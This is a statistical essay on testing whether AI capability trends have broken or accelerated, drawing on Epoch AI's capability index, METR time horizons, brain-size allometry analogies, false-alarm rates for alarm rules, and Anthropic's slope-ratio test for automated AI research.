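The author didn't say whether one coefficient or two could change. By Andrews's thresholds, an F of 7.79 has a p-value of about 0.01 if both level and slope can change, and between 0.05 and 0.10 if only the slope can. Neither matches the reported 0.03. An AI model wrote the code, and the post doesn't describe which dates the code tried or how it calculated the p-value. In March 2026, after the test, METR corrected a mistake in its measurements. The absence of a later break means little, because only a handful of records came after June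 2024, too few to reveal any but a very large change.

### Why the fitted break came before reasoning models

Epoch AI's 90% interval for the date of the ECI break runs from March 17, 2023 to August 19, 2024, which is 24 days before OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Taken literally, the interval would mean that reasoning models didn't cause the acceleration.

But the interval assumes that the two lines join up. Suppose the trend instead jumps by J points at date T, and its slope also increases by h points a year. The old and new lines then cross at

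T − J/h

which is before the jump. A joined line can't represent a jump, so the fit replaces it with an earlier bend, which gives the steeper line time to climb to the new level. This pulls the bend from the true date towards the crossing point. The bend may not go all the way, because models released between the two dates still lie on the old line.

The two lines that Epoch AI published in September 2026, one for non-reasoning and one for reasoning models, are an example. They are 4.7 points apart on September 12, 2024, and their slopes differ by 7.8 points a year. Dividing the gap by the slope difference puts their crossing in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model. Without GPT-4, the gap is 4.9 points and the slopes differ by only 3.4 points a year, so the crossing moves ten months earlier, to April 2023. Leaving out that one model doesn't change the date when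 reasoning models appeared.

A level shift alone can produce the same mistake. Suppose scores rise by 10 points a year across a four-year record of many evenly spaced models, with a single jump of 5 points in the middle. Two joined lines tie for the best fit. One steepens from 10 to 12.2 points a year, a year before the jump, and the other flattens from 12.2 to 10 points a year, a year after it. A forecaster could therefore report either an acceleration or a slowdown, although the underlying rate never changed.

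A forecaster can check whether this happened with the ECI by comparing the joined lines with two separate lines that switch in September 2024. Both fits have four fitted numbers. The joined lines have a level, two slopes and a date, while the separate lines have two levels and two slopes. The table gives the RSS for the 17 records in Epoch AI's December 2025 search, and for the 18 models in its September 2026 data that set an overall record.

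| Records | One line | Joined lines, best bend | Separate lines from September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 to November 2025 | 237 | 138 | 133 |
| March 2023 to June 2026 | 167 | 31 | 19 |

On the older data, the joined lines and the separate lines fit almost equally well. The separate lines have a jump of 4.7 points in September 2024, with slopes of 8.3 before it and 13.5 after, so the data behind the April 2024 date are almost as consistent with a break in September. On the newer data, the separate lines fit clearly better, and the joined lines do not identify a date, because a bend anywhere between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and that of Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 gives the same RSS.

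Epoch AI reached a similar result in its April 2026 report, where it compared curves by how well they predicted later scores. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on three of its four capability measures, ahead of a line with a breakpoint chosen using BIC.

A forecaster can avoid the problem by letting the level change as well as the slope, but this makes the search more demanding. On the 17 older records, a break in both at September 2024 has an F of 5.1, which is above the threshold of 3.8 for a date named beforehand. A forecaster could name that date without looking at the trend, because the first reasoning models were released then. If the date were instead found by searching, the F would be below Andrews's threshold of 5.9.

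The early date is therefore not good evidence against reasoning models as the cause, though it doesn't show that they were the cause. Some of the acceleration may really have started earlier. Non-reasoning models released between February 2024 and February 2025 improved by 10.8 points a year, faster than the 8.3 that Epoch AI estimated for the period before its break. One forum commenter suggested that developers had begun to use more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers, before they released models that reason at length. If so, progress could have sped up in two steps during 2024, with too few records between them for a search to tell them apart.

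## Telling a break from a smooth curve

Tests for level shifts and slope changes usually assume that the trend is straight on each side of a break. If the trend is a smooth curve, lines fitted to different parts of it will have different slopes, and an analyst can mistake the curve for one or more breaks.

### Straight lines through parts of a curve

Take the curve

y = βx + γx²

The quadratic curve y = α + βx + γx² has a slope of β + 2γx at any point. If data points on the curve are spread symmetrically around a centre m, the least-squares line through them has a slope of β + 2γm. Lines fitted separately to two such groups, centred at m₁ and m₂, will therefore differ in slope by 2γ(m₂ − m₁), even though both groups lie on the same curve.

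Suppose an AI score rises smoothly, by 8t + 1.5t² points in t years. A forecaster who fits separate lines to the two halves of the first three years will find slopes of 10.3 and 14.8 points a year, and may report a break in the middle. One who fits a line to each year will find slopes of 9.5, 12.5 and 15.5, and may report two breaks. The lines for the two halves meet exactly at the split, so the curve looks like a change in slope without a shift in level. A clear jump in level is therefore evidence against a smooth curve.

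A straight line fitted to one part of a curve can be badly wrong when extrapolated. *Resizing the largest known extinct rodents* estimates the body mass of the giant rodent *Josephoartigasia monesi* from its skull. In mammals, the relationship between skull size and body mass is curved even on logarithmic axes. Most rodents are small, so a line fitted to rodents alone is too steep for a giant one. That line gives 1,330 kg, while a line fitted to all mammals gives 686 kg. Most of the study's own estimates are below 686 kg.

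### One curve for the mammals

Venditti and colleagues fitted a curve of this form to the logarithms of brain and body mass in 1,504 mammal species. They estimated γ at −0.019, so the slope falls by about 0.04 for every tenfold increase in body mass. The slope is about 44% lower for the largest mammals than for the smallest.

They compared the curve with separate straight lines for ten groups, mostly orders, with more than 20 species each. Both models allowed for shared ancestry and for faster brain evolution on some branches of the tree than on others. The curve was better supported, with a Bayes factor of 156 on a doubled logarithmic scale where anything above 2 counts as support.

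That margin may exaggerate how much better the curve fits. The curve has three coefficients and the ten lines have 20, and a Bayes factor penalises extra coefficients. The penalty is heavier when the prior distribution allows a wider range of values. In their later study of 4,679 animal species, Baker and colleagues gave each coefficient a prior with a standard deviation of 2.5. If the data narrow a coefficient to within about 0.03, including it adds a penalty of about nine points on the same scale. The curve beat separate lines for each class of animal by 69 points in that study, and the penalty could account for much of that margin.

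Other evidence for the curve depends less on such choices. Among the ten groups of mammals, those with a higher average body mass tended to have lines with shallower slopes, with a correlation of −0.63. Across families the correlation was −0.56. Venditti and colleagues found the same pattern in 1,182 bird species, where the correlation was −0.76.

After fitting the curve, Venditti and colleagues found no significant differences in slope or level between the groups of mammals. They think the curve also explains the taxon-level problem, the tendency of slopes to be shallower among close relatives. Mammals have tended to evolve larger bodies, so comparisons between distant relatives, which reach further back in time, involve smaller ancestors on the steeper part of the curve.

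This explanation is probably incomplete. Curvature alone should make the slope steeper in some orders than across all mammals and shallower in others, with a typical order close to the overall slope. But in Burger and colleagues' data, the median order's slope was clearly shallower. Measurement error or differences in level may explain the rest.

Nobody has fully explained why the relationship curves. Venditti and colleagues tested the efficiency of connections within the brain in 104 species and resting energy use in 572, and neither explained the curve. Baker and colleagues traced it to differences within species, because the slope among individuals tends to be shallower in larger species, but they don't know why this is so.

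Some groups still stand out from the curve. Primates are the clearest case, with brain mass increasing on more than 80% of the branches of their family tree and body mass on fewer than 65%. Carnivores also stand out on this comparison. On the branch leading to humans, brain size relative to body size changed 23 times as fast as the background rate for mammals. The rate was also high on the branches leading to living elephants (about 16 times the background) and to an African mouse (21 times). An error in the measured brain mass of a single species could produce a high rate like the mouse's, but human brain mass is too well known for such an error to explain the human rate.

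### The curve or the thirty lines

Smaers and colleagues describe much the same data with 30 grades instead of the single curve. If the single curve is right, a group's slope depends only on body size, so unrelated groups of similar size should have similar slopes. If the grades are right, slopes change on particular branches of the family tree, so animals of the same size can follow quite different lines.

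The published slopes give some support to both a smooth curve and real breaks. If a typical bat weighs 15 grams and a typical carnivoran 5 kilograms, the curve predicts a slope about 0.10 lower for carnivorans, and Smaers and colleagues' lines differ by 0.09. For seals of about 150 kilograms, the curve predicts a slope about 0.15 below that of bats, but the seal line is 0.44 below. The great ape line has a slope of 0.23 and the line for humans and their extinct relatives has a slope of 1.10, although the two groups overlap in body size. A curve that depends only on body size can't produce both slopes, but neither slope is well established.

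The two accounts differ more on slopes than on levels. Venditti and colleagues found rapid change in relative brain size on the branch leading to bats, followed by evolution at about 40% of the background rate. Smaers and colleagues could describe a similar history as a shift to a new line. *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* found two level shifts within primates, one near the origin of monkeys and apes and the other among the monkeys of the Americas. A smooth curve wouldn't separate animals of the same size in this way, but a burst of evolution on one branch could.

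Neither Venditti and colleagues nor Baker and colleagues compared the curve directly with the 30 grades. The straight-line models they tested used taxonomic groups, whereas Smaers and colleagues searched the tree for the best places to put shifts. Baker and colleagues also let each of 51 smaller groups have its own curve, and only five differed significantly from the overall curve. A researcher could compare the single curve with the grades by running the search for grades on brain sizes simulated from the curve and counting the false grades it finds. They could also leave out some species and see whether the curve or the grades better predict those species' brain sizes.

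### Why forecasting error is a better judge than fit

A flexible curve usually fits past data at least as well as a simple one, and very different curves can look almost identical over a short record. For the earlier example of a score that rises by 8t + 1.5t² points, the table shows the error of a single line and of two lines that meet halfway, both fitted to the first three years.

| Period | Error of one line | Error of two lines |
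|---|---|---|
| Typical error during the three years | 1.0 points | 0.25 points |
| Six months later | 4.9 points | 2.1 points |
| One year later | 8.3 points | 4.3 points |
| Two years later | 17.3 points | 11.1 points |

If models scatter around the trend by 1.5 points, a forecaster would need about 140 of them within the three years to separate the broken line from the curve by two standard errors. Epoch AI's two trend lines include 23 models in total. Six months after the fit, the average difference between the broken line and the curve is already larger than the scatter of a single model, so a few new models can be more useful for distinguishing them than all the old ones.

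### Epoch AI's eight curves

In April 2026 Epoch AI used this kind of test to compare eight curves on four capability measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML V2.

| Curve | Score at time t | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for each kind of model | Constant for each kind |
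| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet if BIC favours a bend | Changes at most once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Rises, but by less and less |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises at a pace that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Grows by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

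For the time horizon, which is already on a logarithmic scale, any of the accelerating curves means growth faster than exponential.

Epoch AI used expanding-window validation to compare the curves for the ECI. It fitted each curve to scores up to June 2024 and measured how far it missed the later ones, then added the next score, refitted the curve and repeated the process to the end of the data. Epoch AI had decided beforehand to rank the curves by their error over the six months after each fit, which kept it from picking whichever horizon gave the most striking result. It also calculated errors for four other horizons.

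The reasoning split had the lowest error on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. But several accelerating curves had errors almost as low, and dropping a single observation or one block of days sometimes gave another curve the lowest error. Epoch AI therefore concluded that progress had sped up on these measures, but that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

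The reasoning split also had an unfair advantage, because Epoch AI chose it after seeing what happened. A forecaster in June 2024 couldn't have known to fit a separate line to reasoning models, because developers had not released any. The forecasts also overlap heavily. The period from June 2024 to April 2026 contains fewer than four separate six-month windows, so one surprising model can affect many of the measured errors.

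On WeirdML V2, the single line did best, with no sign of acceleration. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers' recent reinforcement learning has not focused on this kind of task. However, the WeirdML data include only about a year of models before reasoning models, which is too little to detect anything but a large change. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers and developers can train on the results. They are therefore weak evidence of a similar speed-up in other kinds of work.

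The ECI also favours a break over a smooth curve. If all 23 models on Epoch AI's two lines followed one accelerating curve, the lines would cross near the end of 2024, roughly midway between the centres of the two groups. The reasoning line would then be one or two points below the other in September 2024, but it was 4.7 points above.

Epoch AI's stricter rule for including reasoning models explains some of this gap, but probably not all of it, since models scatter around each line by only one or two points. A distorted scale doesn't explain the gap well either, because a smooth change of scale can bend a trend but can't separate two kinds of model that would otherwise have equal scores on the same date.

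### S-shaped growth

Some researchers think that growth in time horizons will soon level off. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to 15 leading models released up to November 2025. Such a curve rises fastest at its inflection point, halfway to the ceiling. They put that point at June 6, 2025, which would mean that growth measured in minutes was already slowing.

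Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason, which is that a model's horizon is the product of its basic ability and its reasoning ability, and each follows its own S-curve. In their account, basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning ability would do so in June 2026. Without another breakthrough, the horizon would then level off. They presented this as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not as a firm forecast.

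The S-curve fitted the past much better than METR's exponential, with a typical error of about 5 minutes against 18. But Ge and colleagues fitted the S-curve to horizons in minutes, while METR fitted the exponential to their logarithms, so comparing errors in minutes favoured the S-curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this is unfair. Fitting in minutes also gives the newest models nearly all the influence on the curve, because a 10% error on a 160-minute horizon counts 1,600 times as much as a 10% error on a four-minute one.

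Even a fair fit can't locate a ceiling that the trend has not yet approached. The early part of an S-curve is almost exactly exponential, and it stays the same if the ceiling is doubled and the inflection point comes one doubling time later. If horizons double every four months, the same early data could therefore come from a curve with a ceiling about 1,000 times higher and an inflection point 40 months later. METR rejects S-curve fits for this reason and because it has seen no sign of a slowdown.

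The forecast failed almost immediately. GPT-5, which OpenAI released two months after the supposed inflection point, had a horizon of 137 minutes. The curve passes close to that value, so its ceiling can't be much above five hours. Ge and colleagues dated their preprint February 9, 2026, and eleven days later METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* cites the forecast as an example of forecasters expecting a trend to level off just when they happen to study it.

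The 12-hour figure is uncertain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that using only unpublished tasks lowers it to about seven hours, and that other reasonable curves lower it by up to 35%. Correcting for errors in the human times might lower it by another 30%. Each of the first two changes alone leaves the estimate above the S-curve's ceiling, as does the third at its central value, but all three together could bring it below. Later models make the case against that ceiling much stronger, because by November 2026 the best could complete tasks that take people about a working week.

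The idea that growth will eventually slow remains plausible. Astral Codex Ten suggests that forecasters who don't understand a trend should expect it to last about as long again as it already has. The resulting estimate depends heavily on the start date. Counting from 2019 gives a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years, but if the current trend began with a break in 2024, the chance is about 50%.

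### Growth faster than exponential

One forum author instead reported that a hyperbolic curve, which becomes infinite on a particular date, fitted METR's time horizons better than an exponential. A second author found that the first had fitted the hyperbolic curve to the horizons in minutes but the exponential to their logarithms, and then compared both curves' errors in minutes. When both were fitted to minutes, the exponential had about half the total squared error. The first author accepted the correction.

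*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring a model's horizon as the task length up to which it is more reliable than people. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's measure over the same period. The difference arises partly because the new horizon is the length at which the success curves of models and people cross, which becomes very large when the curves are nearly parallel.

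Suppose a model has a lead of 2 units of log-odds on one-minute tasks. If it loses 0.2 units each time the task length doubles, the curves cross at 17 hours. If it loses 0.1 units, they cross at two years, and at 0.05 units, they cross at two million years. This problem appeared in later data. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* gives one example in its title, a horizon of more than 800,000 years.

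*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes a more careful comparison. It estimates task difficulty and model ability together, then tries four shapes for the growth of ability over time. All four fit METR's data about equally well, so the growth law remains uncertain. The table gives the average predicted date for two horizons, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Growth of ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
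|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential horizons) | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

The intervals allow for uncertainty within each shape but not for the choice between shapes. They are also too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as exact. The author also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date, but the data hardly changed the prior estimate of that date.

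The November 2026 update of the time horizons allows a rough test. If the record had kept doubling every 4.0 months after November 2025, it would have reached about 39 hours a year later. If growth had instead kept accelerating at its average pace since March 2023, the record would have reached about 84 hours. The update's figure of about a working week is close to the prediction from steady doubling.

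*METR Time Horizons* had described growth of about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. Its best guess was slower growth in 2026–27, though it also considered faster-than-exponential growth. The update's doubling time of 3.6 months is still about tenfold a year. A break in 2024 followed by steady exponential growth therefore predicted the latest horizons better than continued acceleration did. But the two predictions differ by only about a factor of two, and METR's intervals often extend that far in either direction.

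## Judging a single new result and knowing how long to wait

Tests that compare curves or search for breaks need several models released after a change, but forecasters have to respond to a new model as soon as it comes out. They can then calculate how surprising its score would be if the old trend still held, and how many more models they would need before concluding that the trend has changed.

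### Two intervals around one line

A confidence interval describes uncertainty about the line itself, which is the average score expected on a given date. A prediction interval is wider because it has to cover one new model, and models scatter around the line even if the forecaster knows exactly where the line is. For a line fitted to n models, the standard error for one new model released at date x₀ is

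s·√(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx)

Here s is the typical scatter around the line, x̄ is the average release date, and Sxx is the sum of the squared distances of the release dates from that average. The 1 under the root accounts for the new model's own scatter, 1/n for the uncertainty in the line's height, and the last term for the uncertainty in its slope. Without the 1, the formula gives the standard error of the line, which shrinks towards zero with enough data, but the standard error for a new model never falls below s.

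The 13 reasoning models in Epoch AI's fit scatter around the line by 1.16 points, and their average release date is in early September 2025. For November 9, 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, the three terms under the square root are 1, 0.08 and 0.41, so the standard error for a new model is 1.4 points. The standard error is 1.2 points at the average date and would be 1.8 in November 2027 if nobody updated the line.

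| 90% interval for November 9, 2026 | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval for the line | 166.4 | 169.3 |
| Prediction interval from the formula | 165.4 | 170.4 |
| Epoch AI's prediction interval | 164.4 | 173.9 |

A model score of 170 that day would fall outside the confidence interval but inside both prediction intervals, so a forecaster who used the confidence interval would wrongly call it a surprise.

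### The human outlier test

Biologists use the same idea to test whether humans have unusually large brains for a primate. They fit a line to the other primates, predict the human value and check whether the actual value lies outside the prediction interval. *Testing species' deviation from allometric predictions using the phylogenetic regression* explains how to calculate both kinds of interval when species share ancestors.

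Shared ancestry changes the prediction as well as its uncertainty. If chimpanzees are above the line, humans probably are too, because the two species shared most of their evolutionary history. The prediction is therefore

x₀b + cᵀV⁻¹(y − Xb)

where x₀ contains a one and the human body mass, and c lists how strongly the human departure from the line should vary with that of each other species. The first part is the height of the line, and the second adds a share of the relatives' residuals. The standard error becomes

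σ·√(v₀ − cᵀV⁻¹c + dᵀ(XᵀV⁻¹X)⁻¹d), where d = x₀ᵀ − XᵀV⁻¹c

Here σ sets the overall scatter, and v₀ is 1 for a tree of length 1. If the species are unrelated, c is zero and the expression reduces to the ordinary formula.

Suppose humans and chimpanzees share nine tenths of the tree's length. Under Brownian motion, knowing the chimpanzee's residual reduces the first part of the variance from 1 to 1 − 0.9², or 0.19, so the corresponding standard deviation is 44% of what it would be for a species with no close relatives. A residual that would be only moderately surprising for such a species can therefore be very surprising for humans.

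*Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* used a Bayesian version of this test. The researchers left out all hominins, meaning humans and the extinct species on our side of the split from chimpanzees. If they had kept Neanderthals, the prediction for humans would have included part of the change they wanted to detect. They then compared the observed human value with the distribution of values the program predicted.

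They used this outlier test only for traits that fitted Brownian motion. For traits that better fitted a model with several optima, they looked for a shift in the optimum on the human lineage. They found a shift in the relationship between brain and body size when hominins split from other primates, and another when humans and Neanderthals split from other hominins. Within hominins, brains evolved towards larger sizes at an accelerating pace.

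The fossils were essential to that last result. A test on living humans could have shown that our brains are unusually large, but not whether the increase came in one jump or built up over time. An AI forecaster has no such intermediate cases for the latest model, so they have to wait for later models.

Testing a species because it stands out also makes it easier to mistake chance variation for a real exception. If a biologist tested 200 ordinary primate species against a bound that each had a 5% chance of exceeding, about ten would exceed it. The human excess is probably too large for this to matter. If primates scattered around their line with a standard deviation of 0.3 natural-log units, a brain three times the expected size would be 3.7 standard deviations above it. Few AI models are that far above their trend.

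### Claude Fable 5.2 against the trend

Fable 5.2's score of 174 is 6.1 points above the trend for its release date. By the ordinary formula, that is 4.3 standard errors, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand. The score is at the upper edge of Epoch AI's interval, where the chance is about one in 20. The two estimates differ because Epoch AI also allows for uncertainty in the scores.

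Epoch AI took the 500 refits it had used for its slope intervals, added the scatter of models around each line and kept the middle 90% of the combined predictions. This interval extends 6.0 points above the central trend but only 3.5 below. One likely reason is that Epoch AI picks the record-setters anew in each refit, which favours models whose resampled scores happen to be high.

Much of the uncertainty in the scores seems to be shared between models. The last four models on the line each have a 90% interval of about three points either way, yet all four lie within 1.6 points of the line. They would probably scatter more if their errors were independent. Epoch AI fixes GPT-5's score at 150, and an error in the scale above that point would move the newest models up or down together.

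The score of 174 comes from a November fit and the line from a September one, so Epoch AI's wider interval is safer for comparing them. The narrower interval would be closer to the truth if Fable 5.2 and the earlier models had all been scored in the same fit, because a shared error would then partly cancel out. Even the wider interval doesn't allow for the change to a Bayesian model between the two fits.

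A published score of 174 could be anything from 173.5 to 174.5, and the upper end of the interval is 173.9, so rounding alone could move the score across that limit. The difference between 173.8 and 174.0 is too small to separate an ordinary result from a break.

Refits of the index matter more. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 154.0 in Epoch AI's earlier data and 153.1 in September 2026.

The change for GPT-6 Astra was larger. Lee gave it a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, but by the time Fable 5.2 came out, this had risen to 169. The September trend line takes two and a half months to rise three points. New benchmark results for Astra may explain part of the increase, but the change of method may also have raised the scores of all the models near the top.

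Suppose the whole increase came from the scale. If every top model had gained the same three points, Fable 5.2 would have scored 171 on the older scale. If the scale had stretched in proportion above 150, it would have scored about 170. In either case, it would be two or three points above the September trend instead of six, well inside Epoch AI's interval.

Hong places OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra alongside Fable 5.2 at the top of the index in November 2026, with roughly the same score. This makes it less likely that Fable 5.2 was simply lucky, since a rival would have been unlikely to match a lucky score in the same month. But a stretched scale would have raised both models' scores, so they don't count as two independent surprises. The forecaster still can't tell a real change in capability from a change in the scale without rescoring the earlier models.

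### Checking every new record

A 90% prediction interval leaves a 5% chance that a new record will lie above it even if the trend hasn't changed. If a forecaster checks k records and their departures are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^k

The reasoning models on Epoch AI's line set a record every 53 days on average, or about seven times a year. The chance of a false alarm is therefore 30% after one year and 51% after two. If the departures are correlated, the true chance is somewhat lower, but false alarms then tend to come in runs, which makes them more convincing.

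Forecasters who also follow METR's time horizon and Anthropic's own index, where the company's Mythos models stood out, have still more chances to see something surprising. They tend to write about the surprising models and not the ones that fall on the trend line, so readers can't easily tell how many results they checked before reporting a surprise.

One solution is to use a stricter bound for each record. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% over seven records, each one can have only a 0.73% chance of exceeding its bound. With the ordinary formula, this raises the bound from 2.5 points above the line to 4.1. A record six points above the line would exceed either bound, but one only two or three points above it would not exceed the stricter bound.

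### How many new records are enough

To find out whether the slope has changed, the forecaster has to fit a line to the models that follow. Suppose k new records come out at equal intervals of d years. The sum of squared distances of their dates from the average is d²·k(k² − 1)/12, and the standard error of the new slope is therefore

s / (d·√(k(k² − 1)/12))

The old slope is uncertain too. With a scatter of 1.2 points, its standard error is about 0.65 points a year. The standard error of the change in slope is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors.

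The next table gives the statistical power of the test, which is the chance that it detects a real change. The calculations use an old slope of 14 points a year, a scatter of 1.2 points and a new record every 53 days. The test is only for a speed-up and has a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| New records | Months from first to last | Standard error of the change | Power for a 25% rise | Power for a 50% rise | Power for a doubling |
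|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5 | 5.9 | 15% | 32% | 77% |
| 4 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 24% | 59% | 98% |
| 5 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 36% | 83% | Over 99% |
| 8 | 12.2 | 1.4 | 79% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Forecasters often aim for 80% power. Detecting a doubled slope at that level takes four records, or about five months, and detecting a 25% rise takes about eight records, or a year. For a 10% rise, uncertainty in the old slope limits power to about 69%, however many new records there are.

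Waiting longer improves the estimate of a new slope more than getting more releases in the same period. If developers released twice as many record-setting models in one year, the slope's standard error would fall by about 30%. If they kept to the original pace for two years, the number of records would also double, but the standard error would fall by about 65%.

These waiting times are somewhat optimistic because they start from the first new record, which may come out several weeks after the break, and assume that departures from the line are independent. If dependence made the standard errors 50% larger, four records would still give about 80% power to detect a doubling, but a 25% rise would take about 12 records, or 19 months.

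A forecaster can get an answer sooner by assuming that the new line starts from the old one on a known date. Two records, 53 and 106 days after that date, would then give about 90% power to detect a doubling of the slope. But this assumption rules out a level shift. If every new model scored six points higher and the slope stayed at 14 points a year, the same method would estimate that the slope had risen by 25 points a year.

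For the same reason, a test of what happened after Fable 5.2 should leave out Fable 5.2 itself. Forecasters picked it for its high score, and if that score was partly luck, starting a new trend line with it would make the line too flat. At the usual pace, the fourth record after it would come in early June 2027. Forecasters should also follow major releases that don't set a record, because if the score was a fluke, there may be no new record until about April.

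### The simulations of Ho and colleagues

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly their index could reveal a speed-up by simulating one. In their main example, 600 models come out over ten years, and capabilities rise at a steady rate that doubles at the start of 2027. Each model has scores on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. They estimated capabilities from those scores, kept only the frontier models and fitted two lines, choosing the breakpoint from the data. They counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the two slopes exceeded a set threshold.

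With moderate noise, they detected a doubling within two to three months when all models sped up. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. Surprisingly, the size of the acceleration made little difference to detection time.

That is about twice as fast as the five months calculated above, mainly because the simulation has much more useful data. It has 600 models, or 60 a year, all close to the trend. Epoch AI's real data include about as many models a year, but most are small or behind the frontier, and only about seven a year set a record. The simulated scatter in the researchers' example is about 1.3 points on the ECI scale, close to the real figure. With that scatter and 60 models a year, the formula for the slope gives 80% power after 13 models,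 or about two and a half months.

The simulations also produced many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, they still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. Suppose a real doubling occurs in one monitoring period out of ten and the method always catches it. Only about 23% of alarms would be real at a false-alarm rate of 38%, compared with about 69% at a rate of 5%.

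The false alarms occur partly because a slope ratio does not account for how uncertain the new slope is. With real records 53 days apart, a slope through two of them has a standard error of almost 12 points a year. Such a slope will appear to have at least doubled about one time in nine, even if nothing has changed. Choosing the breakpoint from the data makes false alarms even more likely.

The result can also depend on small differences around the threshold. On real data, Ho and colleagues found a possible break in spring 2024 with a slope ratio of 1.95, just short of the 2 they required. When they added data from before 2023, the ratio fell to about 1.7 and the break moved to mid-2024.

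Ho and colleagues call their detection method ad hoc and recommend using it only to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. Epoch AI's summary of the work gives the detection time but not the false-alarm rate. The simulations didn't include gradual accelerations, which would probably be harder to detect early.

### Setting an alarm rule in advance

Ho and colleagues suggest sequential testing methods, which statisticians designed for data that arrive one point at a time. A simple one is the cumulative sum, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for inspecting factory production. After each new record, the forecaster divides its distance above the old trend line by the prediction standard error, subtracts 0.5 and adds the result to a running total. The total resets to zero whenever it becomes negative. If it passes a threshold, such as 3, the forecaster raises an alarm.

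If the old line is well known and departures from it are independent and normally distributed, a threshold of 3 gives one false alarm in about 120 records, or one every 17 years at seven records a year. A threshold of 2 gives one in about 39 records, or one in less than six years. The total would typically pass 3 about two records after the slope doubled, or about five records after it rose by 25%.

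This is faster than testing the new slope, because the running total also uses the height of the old line. But a level shift can also trigger the alarm, so the forecaster should then test the slope using only records that come after the alarm, at times chosen beforehand. For example, the forecaster might plan to test after four records and again after eight, allowing a 2.5% chance of a false alarm each time, which keeps the total chance at or below 5%.

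The rule also has to cover refits of the index. If the total starts at zero, Fable 5.2's six-point excess would take it to 3.8 and raise the alarm at once. If the true excess is two or three points, the total would be between about 1 and 2, too low to raise the alarm. The safest approach is to rescore all the models in one fit whenever the index changes, redraw the old line without the new models and recalculate the total from the beginning.

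Before using the rule, the forecaster should run it on thousands of simulated records with a straight trend, realistic correlations and the same schedule of refits. The simulated false-alarm rate will probably be higher than the textbook one, because the old line was fitted to only 13 models. If so, the forecaster can raise the threshold before any new scores arrive.

The right threshold depends on what follows an alarm. If someone only checks the benchmarks and rescores some models, a false alarm every few years does little harm. A company that would delay training a new model needs stronger evidence, but waiting for it also has a downside. If the slope has doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, models will gain about six points more than the old trend predicted during a five-month wait.

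## Anthropic's test of its own capability trend in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic had to assess a surprising result from its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, which scored well above the trend on the company's internal capability index. One of Anthropic's safety thresholds depends partly on how fast that trend rises.

### The threshold and the slope ratio

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for automated AI research, because AI that speeds up AI development could start a feedback loop. The company reaches the threshold if its models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress undergoes a "dramatic acceleration", such as a doubling, for reasons related to automated research. Anthropic describes a doubling as roughly two years of progress compressed into one.

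Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview introduces a test for such an acceleration. The company scores models on the Anthropic ECI (AECI), its own version of the public index. The AECI draws on about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Like Ho and colleagues, Anthropic then fits one line to the record-setting models before a breakpoint and another to those after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one to get the slope ratio. It repeats the calculation with a breakpoint at each of the three models before the latest one.

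Anthropic uses the test mainly to rule out an acceleration. If capability progress hasn't sped up, AI can't have sped it up, but if it has, the company still has to find out why. Anthropic also refitted the whole index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to check whether the newest model always looks like a break.

For Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the breakpoint. Either an upward shift in the trend line or a steeper slope would produce ratios like these.

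### How a single jump produces a large ratio

Suppose every earlier model lies on a line with slope b, and the latest one is J points above it. If the latest model came out w years after the breakpoint, the score has risen by b·w + J since then. The later slope is therefore b + J/w, and

slope ratio ≈ 1 + J/(b·w)

In its next system card, for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic estimated the slope of the old line at 13.6 points a year and placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above that line. The table applies those figures to two of the breakpoints.

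| Breakpoint | Days before Mythos Preview | Ratio from a 5.8-point jump | Ratio Anthropic found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 134 | 2.2 | 1.9 |

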